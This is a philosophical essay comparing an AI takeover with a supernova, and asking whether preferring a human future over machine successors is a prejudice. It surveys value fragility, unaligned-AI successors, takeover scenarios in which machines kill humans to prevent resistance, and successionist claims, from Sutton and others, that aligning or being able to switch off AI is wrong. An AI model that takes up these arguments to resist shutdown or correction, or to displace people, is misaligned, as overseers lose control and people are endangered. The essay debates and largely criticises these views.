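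Step 2 matters more for the supernova claim. The supplement describes galaxies covered with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all at maximum pleasure forever, and says this would probably be an incomprehensible tragedy compared with the richer future we could have had. But the supernova claim requires a comparison with a supernova, and anyone who thinks pleasure has some value should prefer the tiny brains to nothing. A future could lose 99 per cent of its possible value and still be better than a supernova, so the fragility argument supports the supernova claim only if the future loses all its value.

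Yudkowsky's standard may also be less demanding than the phrase "human values" suggests. He once picked sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and wrote that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these. A machine civilisation could have all three without sharing our taste in food, music or politics.

### The same argument applied to people

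Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, argues that if value is this fragile, human heirs are a danger too. The usual reason for thinking that slightly wrong aims lead to terrible places is that things which go together in ordinary life diverge at the extremes. Tall people tend to be heavy, but the tallest person in a country is rarely the heaviest. Similarly, two neighbours might agree about what makes a good school or a good holiday, but want very different things if each could rearrange a galaxy. Unless we add some assumption about human beings, this reasoning applies not only to machines but to any two people whose values differ a little.

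Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries reply that human values would converge if we knew more and thought for longer. One of them predicted that reflection starting from their own brain would reach the same answers as reflection starting from everybody's, partly because they would want to take other people's views into account. Nobody can test this psychological prediction yet. It also seems doubtful that everyone's values would converge, since some people are sociopaths or sadists, as Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

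Another reply is that differences in values become disastrous only when one agent controls everything. We don't normally think the world gets worse whenever a baby is born who will grow up to disagree with us, because people with different values can trade, compromise and leave each other alone. This is a good reply, but it may apply to machines as well. If many AIs with different aims had to share power, none of them could turn the whole galaxy into what it valued most.

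Carlsmith's argument makes it harder to believe both that value is so fragile that machine successors would leave almost nothing of worth, and that human successors would be safe because they are human. It does not show that machine futures would be good.

### AI that doesn't share our aims

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He meant AIs that he would rather put in control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. This test is very strict, because if the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, and the AI's future must be worth at least that much to pass. An AI civilisation worth half as much as the aligned future would fall well short, but it would still be much better than extinction.

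Christiano thinks people are too quick to sympathize with whatever AI we happen to build. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate as the usual comparison to children. We might get an automated PepsiCo maximizing its profits among the stars rather than automated children making strange art there, and it isn't obvious that the profits would be worth anything. He also worries that engineers will build AIs that seem more human than humans do, so that anyone who doubted them would look like a moral monster. He therefore wants us not to confuse whether we should treat an AI kindly with whether we should be happy with what it would do with the universe.

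He still believes that some unaligned AIs would pass his test. Suppose we ran a simulation of Earth until evolution produced a civilisation. If that civilisation came from the same range of possible civilisations as ours, we would have little reason to think that we would use the universe better. Real AI systems will not come about this way, so the case shows only that a good unaligned successor is possible. One commenter disputed even that, because we would trust such a civilisation only if we expected its values to be close to ours, in which case it would be aligned.

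When Christiano forced himself to guess, he estimated that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25 per cent of the expected value we lose by building it. He thought more reflection might move his estimate to 0 or to more than 90 per cent. Even if he were fairly confident in an unaligned AI, he would prefer an aligned one, because an aligned one would give us time to think and we could still hand over the universe later if that turned out to be best.

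Barnett is more optimistic, partly because he expects less of people. He judges machines as a total utilitarian would, by wanting the greatest possible sum of welfare regardless of whose it is. Few humans have this aim. Apart from having children, the most common reason we create conscious beings is to use them, as when we raise animals for meat. He expects that people with aligned AI would spend most of their resources on their own consumption, and that whether their machines were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious machines did the work more cheaply. He expects the same of unaligned machines, so he sees no strong reason to think their future would contain fewer happy beings than ours.

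We have seen reasons to doubt that training on human writing will pass on human values. But Barnett only needs to show that an AI catastrophe would probably leave behind an AI civilisation rather than an empty universe. He still thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time.

Christiano and Barnett disagree largely about how much good happens by accident. Barnett thinks that conscious satisfaction could be a side effect of pursuing almost any goal. Christiano thinks that such side effects would add little value, because nobody would be trying to make them good. A small group of people who deliberately used a thousandth of the galaxy's resources to create wonderful lives might do more good than a whole civilisation that produced happiness only as a by-product. If Christiano is right, most machine futures would be worth much less than a good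 human one, though they could still be worth more than nothing.

### How Soares grades the possible futures

In 2022 Soares sorted possible futures into seven grades, from almost the best possible to about the worst. The table gives his odds for two scenarios in which humans never build superintelligence. In one, we keep control of our part of the universe. In the other, evolved aliens have a 50 per cent chance of taking it from us, AI that aliens failed to align has a 30 per cent chance of taking it, and we have a 20 per cent chance of keeping it.

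| Grade | Meaning | We keep control | Others may take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Short of that, but at least as good as glorious human civilisations everywhere | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | Short of that, but at least as good as filling the universe with typical fairly happy lives of 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious "meh" | Less good, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience | 7% | 15% |
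| Unconscious "meh" | Less good, but no worse than an empty universe, with little or no experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

Soares warns that his probabilities are rough and unstable, and that he would probably find inconsistencies if he thought about them longer. He calls them "ass numbers" and gives them only because they are more informative than words like "unlikely".

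He expects humanity's own misaligned AI to fall in the unconscious "meh" grade by default, filling its part of the universe with tiny, pointless molecular shapes. He ranks a future in which humans have friendly superintelligence far above one run by unassisted humans, followed by one run by random aliens and then one run by misaligned AI. He suspects that the value drops by a large factor at each step. He prefers aliens to misaligned AI because evolution shaped them, so they are more likely to care about something we would recognize.

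Soares thinks the supernova comparison is about right for most misaligned AI. He bases this on a prediction about what such an AI would do, and he has no objection to non-human minds as such. He hopes we will one day build sentient machines with joys of their own and explore the galaxies with them.

*Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* criticizes the other end of his scale, where he gives humanity a 100 per cent chance of utopia if it succeeds with AI. The post argues that we could align AI with the tasks we set it and still fail to deal with wild animal suffering, catastrophic conflict or the welfare of digital minds. If this is right, we shouldn't compare a realistic machine future with an ideal human one.

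### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these disagreements fit together. Score a flourishing human future 1 and an empty universe 0, and suppose that machines take over and kill everyone. There is a 50 per cent chance that they are conscious. If they are not, their future scores 0. If they are, there is a 20 per cent chance that it is good (0.5), a 10 per cent chance that it is bad (−0.5), and a 70 per cent chance that it is neutral (0). The expected value, which is the average score weighted by probability, is:

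0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.7 × 0) = 0.025

The takeover is therefore worth slightly more than the supernova and one-fortieth as much as the flourishing human future. Rounding its value to zero would barely change a decision about how hard to work on preventing it, which may be why people so often treat the takeover and the supernova alike.

If the chance of a bad future rises to 20 per cent and the chance of a neutral one falls to 60 per cent, the good and the bad cancel out, and the expected value is 0, the same as the supernova's. But neither the good futures nor the bad ones are anything like a supernova. One is a galaxy of beings who are glad to be alive, and another is a galaxy of beings who wish they weren't. A bet of a thousand pounds on a fair coin also has an expected value of zero, but whoever takes it ends up a thousand pounds richer or poorer.

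The chance that the machines are conscious affects the size of the expected value, but it can't turn a positive value into a negative one. Lowering that chance from 50 per cent to 1 per cent in the first calculation reduces the expected value from 0.025 to 0.0005. Whether the value is positive depends on how the good futures compare with the bad ones. Barnett and Soares could therefore disagree enormously about machine consciousness and still agree on whether a takeover would be better or worse than nothing.

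If value is fragile, even the happiest machine civilisations might lack most of what we value. If a good future therefore scores 0.01 instead of 0.5, and everything else in the first calculation stays the same, the expected value falls to −0.024. Pain alone may be enough to make a future dreadful, even though a wonderful one may need many ingredients. So someone who believes that value is fragile also needs a reason to think that suffering would be rare before concluding that a takeover would be worth about zero.

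### How a takeover could be worse than a supernova

A supernova would end all the suffering on Earth, whereas a machine civilisation could create more than there has ever been. In their work on risks of astronomical suffering, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor describe one way this might happen without cruelty. Pain is widespread among animals, probably because it is useful for guiding behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed huge numbers of worker minds might give them the capacity for pain if that made them work better. With no rivals or partners, it might have no reason to develop the empathy that humans evolved.

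How likely this is depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If a very simple program can suffer, a machine that did not care about suffering could easily create enormous numbers of suffering minds by accident. But if suffering requires a particular, complicated kind of self-awareness, it may be rare. *Losing the Future* argues that the most efficient way to make decisions would not use pleasure or pain at all. It uses this argument to explain why the future might contain no joy, but the argument is equally a reason to expect less suffering.

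In the first calculation, a bad future scored only −0.5, which may be far too mild. If bad futures score −1, making them as bad as a flourishing human future is good, the expected value is zero. If they score −5, the expected value is −0.2, and the supernova is clearly better, even though only one in twenty takeovers leads to a bad future.

A takeover by machines that felt nothing could also be worse than a supernova, which would leave distant galaxies free for others. The machines might fill regions of space that another civilisation would otherwise have used. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that if valuable alien life could exist in the part of the universe we can reach, a worthless AI that spreads through it is much worse than a nuclear war that destroys only us.

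This depends on whether there are other civilisations. Kurzweil thought there probably aren't, since we see no sign of their engineering. Soares replies, in effect, that we shouldn't expect to see any. Civilisations that expand at close to the speed of light arrive soon after their light does, so they would be visible from any one place for perhaps a few million years before they reached it. He thinks intelligent life may be fairly common, but that the nearest is probably more than 100 million light years away.

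Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that aliens would have used the space our machines would take, and that their civilisation would have scored 0.5. Leaving the space empty is then worth 0.15. The takeover was worth only 0.025 in the first calculation, so the supernova is now much the better outcome. With the other numbers unchanged, the takeover would match it only if 70 per cent of conscious machine futures were good, instead of 20 per cent. Humans who spread through space would displace the same aliens. A flourishing human future, worth 1, would still be much better than leaving the space empty, but a human future worth only 0.1 would be worse for the universe than our disappearance.

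## Whether it is a prejudice to prefer a human future

Many people would want the future to belong to humans even if the machines that came after us would live well, perhaps much better than we do. When Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist", he was comparing that wish to racism, in which people favour a group only because they belong to it.

According to Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Page reportedly sees the arrival of digital minds as a natural and desirable further stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and thinks that things will almost certainly go well if we leave those minds free. He reportedly expects many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one wins. But something natural may not be desirable, and the winner of a competition for resources may not be the best in any other way. For example, rats have wiped out the birds on many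 islands, which doesn't show that the islands are better off.

Musk replied that he was pro-human, but his later statements are harder to interpret. In 2014, as Arena recalls, he tweeted that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he still had concerns about AI safety. In December, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*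 (2026), he said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop. These remarks are compatible, because someone can think it would be good for machines to flourish among the stars and still very much want humans to be there too.

### The case for replacing ourselves

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, made the case against preferring humans much more carefully in 2017. His argument goes roughly like this:

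1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love.
2. We can leave out many human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. Artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than ours, and could make more efficient use of the Earth's resources.
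4. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations will be.
5. Replacing ourselves would cost us comparatively little.
6. We should therefore engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller assumes the first two steps, and whether we could make conscious machines is a separate dispute. He defends step 4 by comparing it with a duty most people accept, which is not to keep heating the planet for our own profit. A different policy would lead to different people being born, so those who suffer from the heat could not say that they would have been better off under it. Continuing to heat the planet must therefore be wrong because we would be choosing a worse future over a better one. Shiller thinks we then have a similar reason to choose a very good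 future over an ordinary one. He also points out that most large policies both help and harm later generations, so we could hardly do anything if only the harm counted.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation having fewer human children until there are none, with the last people having artificial creatures for company as well as each other. He claims only that this would be the good and decent thing for our species to do. He leaves open whether we would have a duty to do it, and he would not stop anyone from having children. His argument therefore supports something like the heirs but does not support a takeover.

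Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes our lives deeper. He replies that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by luck. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He answers that it is probably easier to start again than to repair a body that wasn't designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and land. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that if diversity did require humans, we could keep a token number of them in small communities. He concedes more here than he suggests, because humanity would not be extinct if those communities existed.

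Step 5 seems to be the weakest. Many people want grandchildren, and many who don't would still be sad to think that humanity would soon die out. If Samuel Scheffler is right that much of what we do depends on our confidence that others will live after us, the loss would be greater still. Shiller says that such attachments lead to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or species, and that we should set these biases aside when we judge the argument. But we are also attached to our friends and children, and few people would call that a bias. We can't decide whether frustrating the wish for a human future should count as a loss until we know which kind of attachment it is.

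### Letting the better mind win

Shiller wants us to design our successors with great care. Others who welcome replacement would rather leave the machines alone. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, thinks of AIs as children. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents would not want that button, but they would restrain a grown son who was about to kill somebody, and most of us would think less of them if they didn't.

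The interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. He said "I think it would be OK" if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That condition is far from certain, and Sutton didn't say what would make one universe better than another. He said that we are the most interesting part of the universe at present, but that this might change.

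The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future instead of us. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, understands him to mean that we ought to create a species better than our own and then get out of its way. Faggella has described such a being as "above man as man is above rodents". Even if we accept this ranking, it may not follow that we should give way. Most people think that humans matter more than mice and that we may keep mice out of our homes, but it would be strange to conclude that mice ought to make way for more humans, or that a mouse is prejudiced if it runs away from us.

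Sigal Samuel reported on this group, whom she calls AI successionists, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), and called for a new humanism before they win. By her definition, they see AI as our rightful heir and believe that, because it could become morally better than us, it would be wrong to keep it down or even to align it with human values. Torres objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label hides a larger group who reject successionism but also want posthumans to replace us, provided they are transformed versions of ourselves.

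Shiller expects artificial creatures to live well because he assumes that we will choose their traits. Successionists in Samuel's sense think it wrong to shape the machines, so they can't use his argument. They could still argue that a mind much wiser than ours would discover what is good without our help, but this assumes that intelligence leads to good values, which is disputed.

### Williams and the aliens

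In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that we can care about ourselves without being important to the universe. He thought that human beings are important to human beings, but that the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter or fail to matter. People who call us insignificant in the cosmos therefore make the same mistake as people who used to think we were at the centre of it. Sutton's remark about holding the universe back seems open to this criticism, because we can't hold anyone back if nobody is waiting for the best universe.

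Williams also thought the comparison with racism was poor. Racists have usually felt obliged to give a reason beyond "he's black". They have claimed that black people were less intelligent or less honest, which would at least have been relevant if it had been true. But "she's a human being" is a good reason to pull a stranger out of a river, and we don't feel that anything is missing from it.

Williams then imagined that benevolent, fair and far-sighted aliens arrive. They study our history, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve while we are in it, and decide to remove us. Their reasoning may be excellent, and a human who found it convincing might want to help them. Williams thought the rest of us could reasonably ask which side that person was on.

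But people have asked that question in support of some very bad causes. Segregationists asked it of white Southerners who supported civil rights, and called them traitors to their race. It also doesn't help much that racists have usually offered further reasons for siding with their own race, because a man who said, "I know they're just as good as we are, but I'm white and I'm sticking with my own," would be more honest than most racists but no better.

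Williams's example also has the same fault as a comparison between the heirs and the strangers, because the aliens intend to get rid of us. If a tribe in the Amazon resisted an empire that would manage the forest better, nobody would call its members racist, because they have a right not to be removed, whoever the newcomers are. To test whether preferring our own kind is ever acceptable, we need a case in which nobody is driven out.

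Imagine that a small island can support only two hundred people. The islanders could have children, or they could have none and leave the island to settlers who would be healthier and more cheerful than their children. Most of us would think they may have the children. But they would be wrong to sink the settlers' boat, or to let the settlers land and then treat them as servants. So a preference about who will exist seems easier to defend than a preference about how to treat those who already exist.

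This gives us a better way to distinguish preferring humans from racism. Racism harms people who exist. Even a white supremacist who only hoped that no more black children would be born would be showing contempt for black people alive now. But a machine that has not been made cannot be insulted by our decision not to make it. Our case for preferring humans is therefore strongest before any machines exist that can suffer or have plans of their own. Once they exist, treating them badly because they are not human would look much more like what Page was complaining about.

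Williams pointed out that the only question we can ask about other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't take part in deciding. If successors were as capable as Shiller supposes, they could take part, and they might ask why they should accept an arrangement that always put humans first. "We're human" would not be much of an answer to them, although it may be enough when we talk among ourselves.

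### Cohen on keeping what we have

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended one conservative view, that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist even when we could replace them with something more valuable. If a museum could exchange every painting it owned for a slightly better one, a person who cared only about the total amount of value would recommend the exchange. Cohen thought that such a person had misunderstood what it is to value a painting, because we value the painting itself and not just the amount of beauty it holds.

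Cohen distinguished two attitudes. In particular valuing, we value a thing as the particular thing it is, so an equally good substitute would not do. In personal valuing, we value it because of its connection with us, as someone might keep a worn-out teddy bear that nobody else would want. Both seem to apply to humanity. Shiller treats people as places where well-being can occur, and notes that we could use the same land and energy to produce more of it elsewhere. Cohen would say that this leaves out the value of the people themselves.

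But Shiller's plan doesn't destroy any particular person, since everyone now alive lives out a normal life. Cohen's principle can therefore protect humanity only if humanity itself is the valuable thing we keep, as a college remains the same college while its fellows come and go. This seems reasonable, but it means that what the principle protects depends on what humanity is. If the heirs were a continuation of human civilisation, the principle might give us reason to look after them as well.

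Cohen also meant the principle to have limits. He didn't think that we should keep existing things whatever the alternative, and he was not conservative about injustice. Someone who refuses to exchange a good painting for a slightly better one may still sell it to pay for a child's operation. Shiller thinks that the gain from replacement could be enormous, since a perpetual utopia would go on producing benefits forever. If he is right, a modest preference for what already exists will not outweigh that gain. Anyone who relies on Cohen has to say how much better the machines' lives would have to be before we ought to let them replace us, and it is hard to see how to choose a figure.

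Cohen's principle concerns whether to exchange one valuable thing for another that might be more valuable, so it can't support the claim that a machine future is worth no more than a supernova. If the replacement were worthless, we wouldn't need a special principle to reject the exchange.

### Frick on the survival of humanity

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it brings about. He wants to explain why it would be bad if people stopped having children, without relying on the claim that we owe it to possible people to create them. Many philosophers doubt that we could owe anything to people who will never exist. If Frick is right, we have reason to ensure that humanity survives, just as we may have reason to save a language from dying out, but we don't have to maximize the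 number of people or speakers.

In explaining why humanity is valuable, Frick mentions our capacities for language and rational thought, our response to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and our sense of history. Our machine successors could have all of these. Frick could say that humanity is valuable because it has these capacities, but then successors who shared them could carry on that value, and our extinction might be no great loss. He could instead say that humanity is valuable as one particular thing with its own history, which successors could not replace. They might still have a final value of their own, just as French would still be worth having if English disappeared.

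Frick's view may also require only a small human population. A language survives if a few thousand people go on speaking it, and perhaps humanity would survive if a few thousand people went on living in Shiller's villages. As Shiller points out, nearly all our resources could then go to artificial creatures. This would be compatible with Frick's view, so people who want humans to inherit the galaxy will need some other argument for it.

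### Hoel and the Shakespeare Test

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes it as a moral axiom that humanity should remain human. He gives two reasons for accepting it. The first is that our moral ideas stop working for creatures very unlike us. He asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that could make endless copies of itself. The second is that humanness has a moral value beyond happiness. The people of *Brave New World* are happy, but the book describes a nightmare because they have lost human relationships and human ways of living. Hoel finds the same value in the plaster casts of people who died at Pompeii holding hands and sheltering their children.

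Because "human" is hard to define, Hoel proposes a Shakespeare Test. A future civilisation passes if it still reflects something of what Shakespeare wrote about and its members can appreciate him. People who lived on other planets and had abolished disease or even death could pass. Hoel thinks a planet-wide group mind would fail because it would have no lovers, families or enemies. Unconscious machines would also fail, even if they praised the plays, because they could not enjoy them.

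Hoel's test doesn't separate humans from machines the way he wants it to. If our machine heirs were conscious, and people had brought them up on *King Lear*, they might understand the play better than most of us do. A human community that had never developed anything like drama might fail the test. So the test seems to measure closeness to a certain kind of life, which some machines could share.

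Hoel's two reasons also conflict. If our ethics doesn't apply to very strange minds, then we don't know how to judge their future, so we can't call it a horror, as he repeatedly does, or say that it is as bad as a supernova. Hoel also thinks we are right to sympathize more with creatures whose lives are closer to our own, but the same feeling has often made people care less about foreigners.

Hoel acknowledges that a future in which people remain recognizably human will contain racism and nationalism, and might contain religious wars or another holocaust. He prefers it anyway, because humans also ended slavery, discovered antibiotics and sing along to the radio. One of his readers drew the opposite conclusion, blaming our treatment of the planet on the human habit of giving small inconveniences today more weight than later disasters. The reader thought we might save humanity only by making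 it less human. An axiom can't settle a disagreement with somebody who doesn't accept it, and Hoel and his reader could want different things even if they agreed about every fact.

### When the numbers are against us

Most people who prefer a human future also believe that humans matter more than other creatures, so they see no conflict between what they want and what is fair. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how easily widely held views could create one. Many philosophers think that a being that can consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as we can deserves at least equal rights with us. It is not unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon be able to do this. If both are true, and the systems are numerous and want different things than we do, our interests may often have to give way.

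The argument doesn't require especially impressive machines. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine people living modestly as maintenance workers on a planet covered with server farms, which have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy AIs. Multiplying the number of AIs by the chance that they exist gives an expected trillion, or about 125 for each person now alive. Anyone who adds up welfare this way will put the AIs' welfare ahead of people's, even though the AIs probably don't exist.

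People appeal to reason, creativity and emotional depth to explain why they would save one human instead of ten million ants. But if we use these qualities to justify preferring a human future, then a machine with more of them ought to come before us. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to say that humans are just above the only threshold that matters. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe, this is suspiciously convenient for us.

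To correct for human bias, they suggest imagining a visitor from space who knows our science and our range of ethical views, and who has to balance the interests of everything on Earth that might be able to feel. They doubt that the visitor would give us the priority that we give ourselves. Williams described a very similar situation but drew a different lesson from it. He distrusted the idea of an ideal observer who takes in everybody's suffering at once, partly because he suspected that anyone who felt all the suffering on the planet would want to destroy the planet. That possibility may be a reason not to let even the fairest judge decide our future.

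In *The Moral Circle*, one of the books that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, Jeff Sebo denies that humans matter more than other beings, but allows us to favour those we have close bonds with and those we are better able to help. He also thinks that our species is at an early stage of its education and may put itself first to some extent while it learns. But once we could afford to spend most of our resources on nonhumans, he thinks we might have a duty to do so.

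Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether we should accept the conclusion that humans should come second, or reject it as absurd and infer that at least one premise is false. But even someone who accepts the conclusion need not think that the machines may get rid of us. Five patients who need organs together have more at stake than one healthy visitor to the hospital, but the surgeon still may not kill the visitor for organs. If humans have rights of this kind, the machines may not kill us even if their interests outweigh ours a hundred times over.

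### Why the idea appeals to people

Each side in this dispute has a theory about why the other holds its view. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in the essay excerpted by Slashdot, described conversations in which AI researchers said that having children makes people too committed to the human species, and talked as if a "mind virus" made others favour people over AI. Lanier thought that few people believed this, but that they were "positioned in stations of great influence".

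In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies the diagnosis to successionists instead. He argues that their ideas spread because they relieve a tension. Most people who build advanced AI know why it might be dangerous, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and they grew up believing that technology makes life better. The thought of becoming obsolete is sad, the thought of a catastrophe is worse, and nobody wants to be on the losing side of history. An ideology in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good would remove all this discomfort.

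Kulveit thinks people can build such an ideology from ideas already in circulation. Some make humanity seem less worth saving, for example by dwelling on our cruelty. Others make AI seem more deserving, by calling it our child or by comparing a preference for humans with racism. Still others present the outcome as inevitable. He adds that AI systems may now help spread these ideas, since people are more likely to protect and help a chatbot personality that persuades them it deserves moral consideration.

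This is a plausible account of why the belief is attractive, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. A frightened patient has a strong motive to believe that a drug will cure her, and the drug may still cure her. Kulveit says at the start that he is setting aside whether successionist claims are true. One commenter still thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and pointed out that a very similar essay could be written about people who worry about AI safety.

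Kulveit's account can weaken one kind of evidence. If a belief would spread among AI researchers whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them hold it is only weak evidence for it. Similarly, natural selection would probably have made us fond of our own children and our own kind whether or not they deserved it, so the strength of our feelings doesn't show that we are right to favor them. We still have to examine the arguments on both sides.

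In an appendix, Kulveit says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then talk as if they had shown that the kinds we are likely to get would be good. He thinks humans are still far from as wise as they could become, so we should postpone any decision about succession. He also points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would have to come about mainly through force or trickery. This is a good objection to Page and Sutton. Shiller has already ruled out force, so against him it shows only that too few people may ever volunteer for his plan.

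### Refusing the machines without calling them worthless

A father who can save either his own daughter or two children he doesn't know from a fire may choose his daughter. But he would be terribly wrong to think that the other children's deaths didn't matter, or to see no difference between a fire that killed all three and one that the other two escaped. Partiality justifies putting his daughter first, but not treating other children as worthless.

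The same is true of humanity. Let H be the value of a human future and M the value of a machine future, as an impartial judge would see them, with an empty universe at 0. Somebody who is partial to humans multiplies H by some number k, and prefers the human future whenever k × H is greater than M. If k is 3, she will turn down a machine future that is twice as good as ours but accept one that is four times as good. A larger k makes her turn down even better machine futures, but it doesn't change M. If M is above zero, she still has a reason to prefer the machine future to an empty universe.

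She would have to multiply M by zero to reach the supernova claim, and none of the four defences of partiality gives her a reason to do that. Williams asks us to take our own side in a conflict, and Cohen assumes that what we refuse may be better than what we keep. Frick's argument is about the value of humanity and doesn't lower the value of anything else. Hoel comes closest, since he thinks that anything inhuman will be "unrecognizable and immoral", but he makes an exception for judgements by its own alien standards.

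Someone who prefers a human future might grant that the machines' happiness is real but object that it isn't *for humanity*. Even if she is right, that happiness could still matter. A stranger's inheritance isn't for her either, but she would think it matters whether the stranger inherits a house or the house burns down.

The difference would matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose that machines are about to kill everyone, and that their future would be half as good as ours, so that H is 1 and M is 0.5. Our last weapon has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the machines and saving us, and a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything on Earth, including the machines. If we give humans k times as much weight as machines, using the weapon is worth 0.1 × k and not using it is worth 0.5, so we should use it only if k is greater than 5. Someone who gives humans ten times as much weight should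 therefore use it, and someone who gives them twice as much should not. But a person who believes that the machines' future has no value should use it even if its chance of saving us is one in a million.

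## What successors could give the people alive before them

People care about many things they will never see. They take out life insurance, plant oaks and ask friends to look after the dog. So even if a future has to mean something to the people alive now, the supernova claim is less obvious than it can look. People who die in a takeover will never hear the machines' music or learn whether anyone finished their work, but they could still care about those things while they are alive.

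### Death by takeover and death by supernova

The most obvious loss for people alive now would be their lives. On the equivalence view, a takeover and a supernova that kill everyone with the same suffering are equally bad. If the machines killed everyone instantly, without pain or warning, how bad this would be on that view depends on whether death harms people who don't suffer. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought it doesn't, because once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. An equivalence theorist who disagrees with Epicurus will think the instant killing very bad.

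Successors can matter a little even on this view. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world, and people facing extinction couldn't do that. Knowing that humanity was about to disappear might cause a kind of despair that smaller disasters don't. If the last people believed that heirs would carry on after them, some might despair less, and the process of going extinct would be less bad. An equivalence theorist should count that relief, though not the heirs' later lives.

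Two events can be equally bad even if only one of them is wrong. A supernova that killed everyone would wrong nobody, because nobody would have caused it. A machine that understood what it was doing and killed us for the Earth's iron would wrong every one of us. If the machine understood nothing, the people who built it and ignored the danger would have wronged us, much as the owners of a dam are to blame if it bursts because they saved money on concrete. Most of us would care about this difference. In this respect, a takeover that killed everyone would be worse than a supernova, however well the machines lived afterwards.

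But a takeover might not kill everyone. Guesses by people who think about AI risk range from about a one-in-four chance that it would to near certainty. Those who give low figures point out that sparing us would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the machines could eventually reach, so even a faint concern for us might be enough. Others reply that a faint concern can be outweighed every time, just as someone who likes tea but prefers coffee may always order coffee. They add that machines not yet sure of winning might kill us to stop us from fighting back. If a minority survived the takeover, they would get to live out their lives, whereas the supernova would have killed them.

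### If nobody came after us

Suppose you knew that you would live to a normal age, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures later published in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler thought that few of us would shrug this off because we'd be gone by then. Our dismay would show that we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubted that we would weigh the consequences to decide whether the asteroid was good on balance, although it would end torture as well as friendship.

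Much of the dismay would be for our families and friends. To set that aside, Scheffler turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. The infertility doesn't make anyone die early, yet most people in the novel sink into apathy and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler found this plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that in such a world people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and stop caring about them. (By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die.)

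Scheffler expected some activities to suffer more than others. Cancer research would be especially vulnerable, because success may be far off and would mostly benefit later patients. Artists would lose their later audiences, and people who keep up a tradition would lose the successors they were keeping it up for. Comfort and pleasure seemed safest, though he wasn't sure even of those.

Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. If the infertile world would nonetheless drive us to despair, Scheffler concluded, then in some ways it matters more to us that people we'll never meet come into existence than that we ourselves survive. That would make us less selfish than we tend to assume. The despair in the novel may only be shock, since most of its characters grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler thought that people who had always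 known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start, but it's hard to see how anyone could check this.

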